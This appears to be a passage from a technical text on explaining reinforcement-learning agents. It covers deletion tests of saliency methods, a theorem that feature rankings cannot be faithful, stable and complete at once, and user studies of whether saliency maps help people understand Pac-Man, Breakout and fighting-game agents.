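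| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Patch excluded from the computation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks slightly worse than a random order when black patches replace the deleted ones, but is clearly better when the network leaves the deleted patches out of its computation. Poolpol and colleagues think the extreme values of black patches disrupt the network so much that the order of deletion hardly matters. Even a random order lowers confidence quickly with black patches, which fits this explanation. The deletion method also changes which of the two best methods comes first, but the differences between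 those two are within the margin of error.

This network can skip a patch because it is a transformer, which processes an image as separate patches. An ordinary control network needs a number for every feature, unless it was trained to work with missing inputs, as in *EXPOSURE*. Even with a realistic number, a feature may look unimportant because another feature can serve the same purpose, as the distance can for the arrow on the road sign.

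Some researchers retrain the model after deleting a feature, so that it can adapt to the new inputs. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the new model may rely on different features. Suppose the original model used only x₁, and a new model without x₁ does equally well using x₂. The test would wrongly make x₁ look unimportant to the original model.

### Correlated features and retrained agents

Retraining can also change a ranking that was correct. Suppose two networks, trained in the same way from different random starts, both drive perfectly, but one uses the arrow on the road sign and the other uses the distance. A method that correctly identifies the input each network uses must rank the two features in opposite orders.

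Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this observation into a theorem. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

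The theorem applies if, for two correlated features j and k, training can produce one model in which j has the higher attribution and another in which k does. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, so suppose it places j above k. If it is stable, it does so for both models. But k has the higher attribution in one of them, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model. The same argument works if the ranking places k above j.

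Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also surveyed 77 public datasets for ordinary prediction models and found unstable rankings in 68% of them. When two features are interchangeable and training favors neither, retraining can reverse their order half the time.

Even under the theorem, sorting one fixed agent's own scores gives a faithful ranking of its features, and the ranking is complete if no two scores are equal. This is enough for an engineer debugging that agent. Stability matters for broader claims, such as that agents trained in a certain way rely mainly on the arrow. Caraker and colleagues also distinguish between explaining one model and explaining a class of models.

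"Faithful" here means only that the ranking matches the attribution scores, whatever method produced them. A ranking by gradients can be faithful in this sense and still be wrong about what would cause a crash.

One can test a broader claim by training several agents and comparing their scores. Suppose that in five agents, the arrow's score exceeds the distance's by 0.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. The average difference is 0.06 and its standard error is 0.09, so the order isn't reliable. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models in such cases and reporting a tie between interchangeable features. For agents, this would mean at least 25 training runs. The average might also describe none of the agents, if half of them use only the arrow and half use only the distance.

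Conditional Shapley values rank the arrow and the distance equally even without averaging over agents, but only because the two networks behave identically in every state they visit. Separately trained agents rarely do, and Caraker and colleagues report that conditional averaging doesn't remove the problem for features with equal causal effects.

Interventions help because they can separate features that normally change together. Caraker and colleagues calculate that the number of trials needed to distinguish the effects of two features is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the correlation that remains after the intervention. A ρ of 0.9 requires 100 times as many trials as a ρ of 0. A simulator that can change one feature without changing the other therefore has a large advantage over a log of past behaviour.

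### Correct rankings and useful ones

A correct explanation may still not help the people who see it. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this with 133 participants and three Pac-Man agents. One agent had the normal reward, one earned reward only for eating power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Participants watched short clips of the agents playing. Some saw random moments, while others saw moments when the agent's best action was worth much more than its second-best, with near-duplicates removed. Half of each group also saw a saliency map over the game. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent and choose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

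| Clips | Saliency map | Average score for picking objects | Chose the better agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Selecting the clips made a large difference to how well people picked the objects. Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve results in either task. People who saw the maps more often mentioned, correctly, that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. But fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for choosing objects referred to the maps, and some participants found the highlighting hard to see or irrelevant.

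This result doesn't show that the maps were wrong. Huber and colleagues scored the answers mainly by what each agent's reward had trained it to pursue, so a map could correctly show what the network responded to without helping participants find the expected objects. Randomly chosen clips may also contain few moments that show the agent's goal.

Saliency maps did seem to help in Greydanus and colleagues' survey of 31 students. The students watched a Breakout agent that used the hint pixels and a control agent that couldn't, and judged which had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose the control agent after seeing plain videos, and 18 did after seeing the same videos with saliency maps. All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from watching the agents a second time. But the fault was in one conspicuous place, which the map highlighted, and many students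 explained that they had changed their minds because the other agent was looking at "the green dots".

Xiong and colleagues describe a case from the fighting game *Naraka: Bladepoint*. Its computer-controlled players kept attacking twice before using a special skill, where an expert would attack only once. TabularSHAP showed that the main reason they didn't use the skill after the first attack was a feature that marked the skill as unavailable. The developers traced this to a bug that made the game treat a character as no longer on the ground after an attack. After they fixed it, the agents learned the expert's combination. The fix also tested the explanation, which had implied that correcting the feature would change the behaviour in this way.
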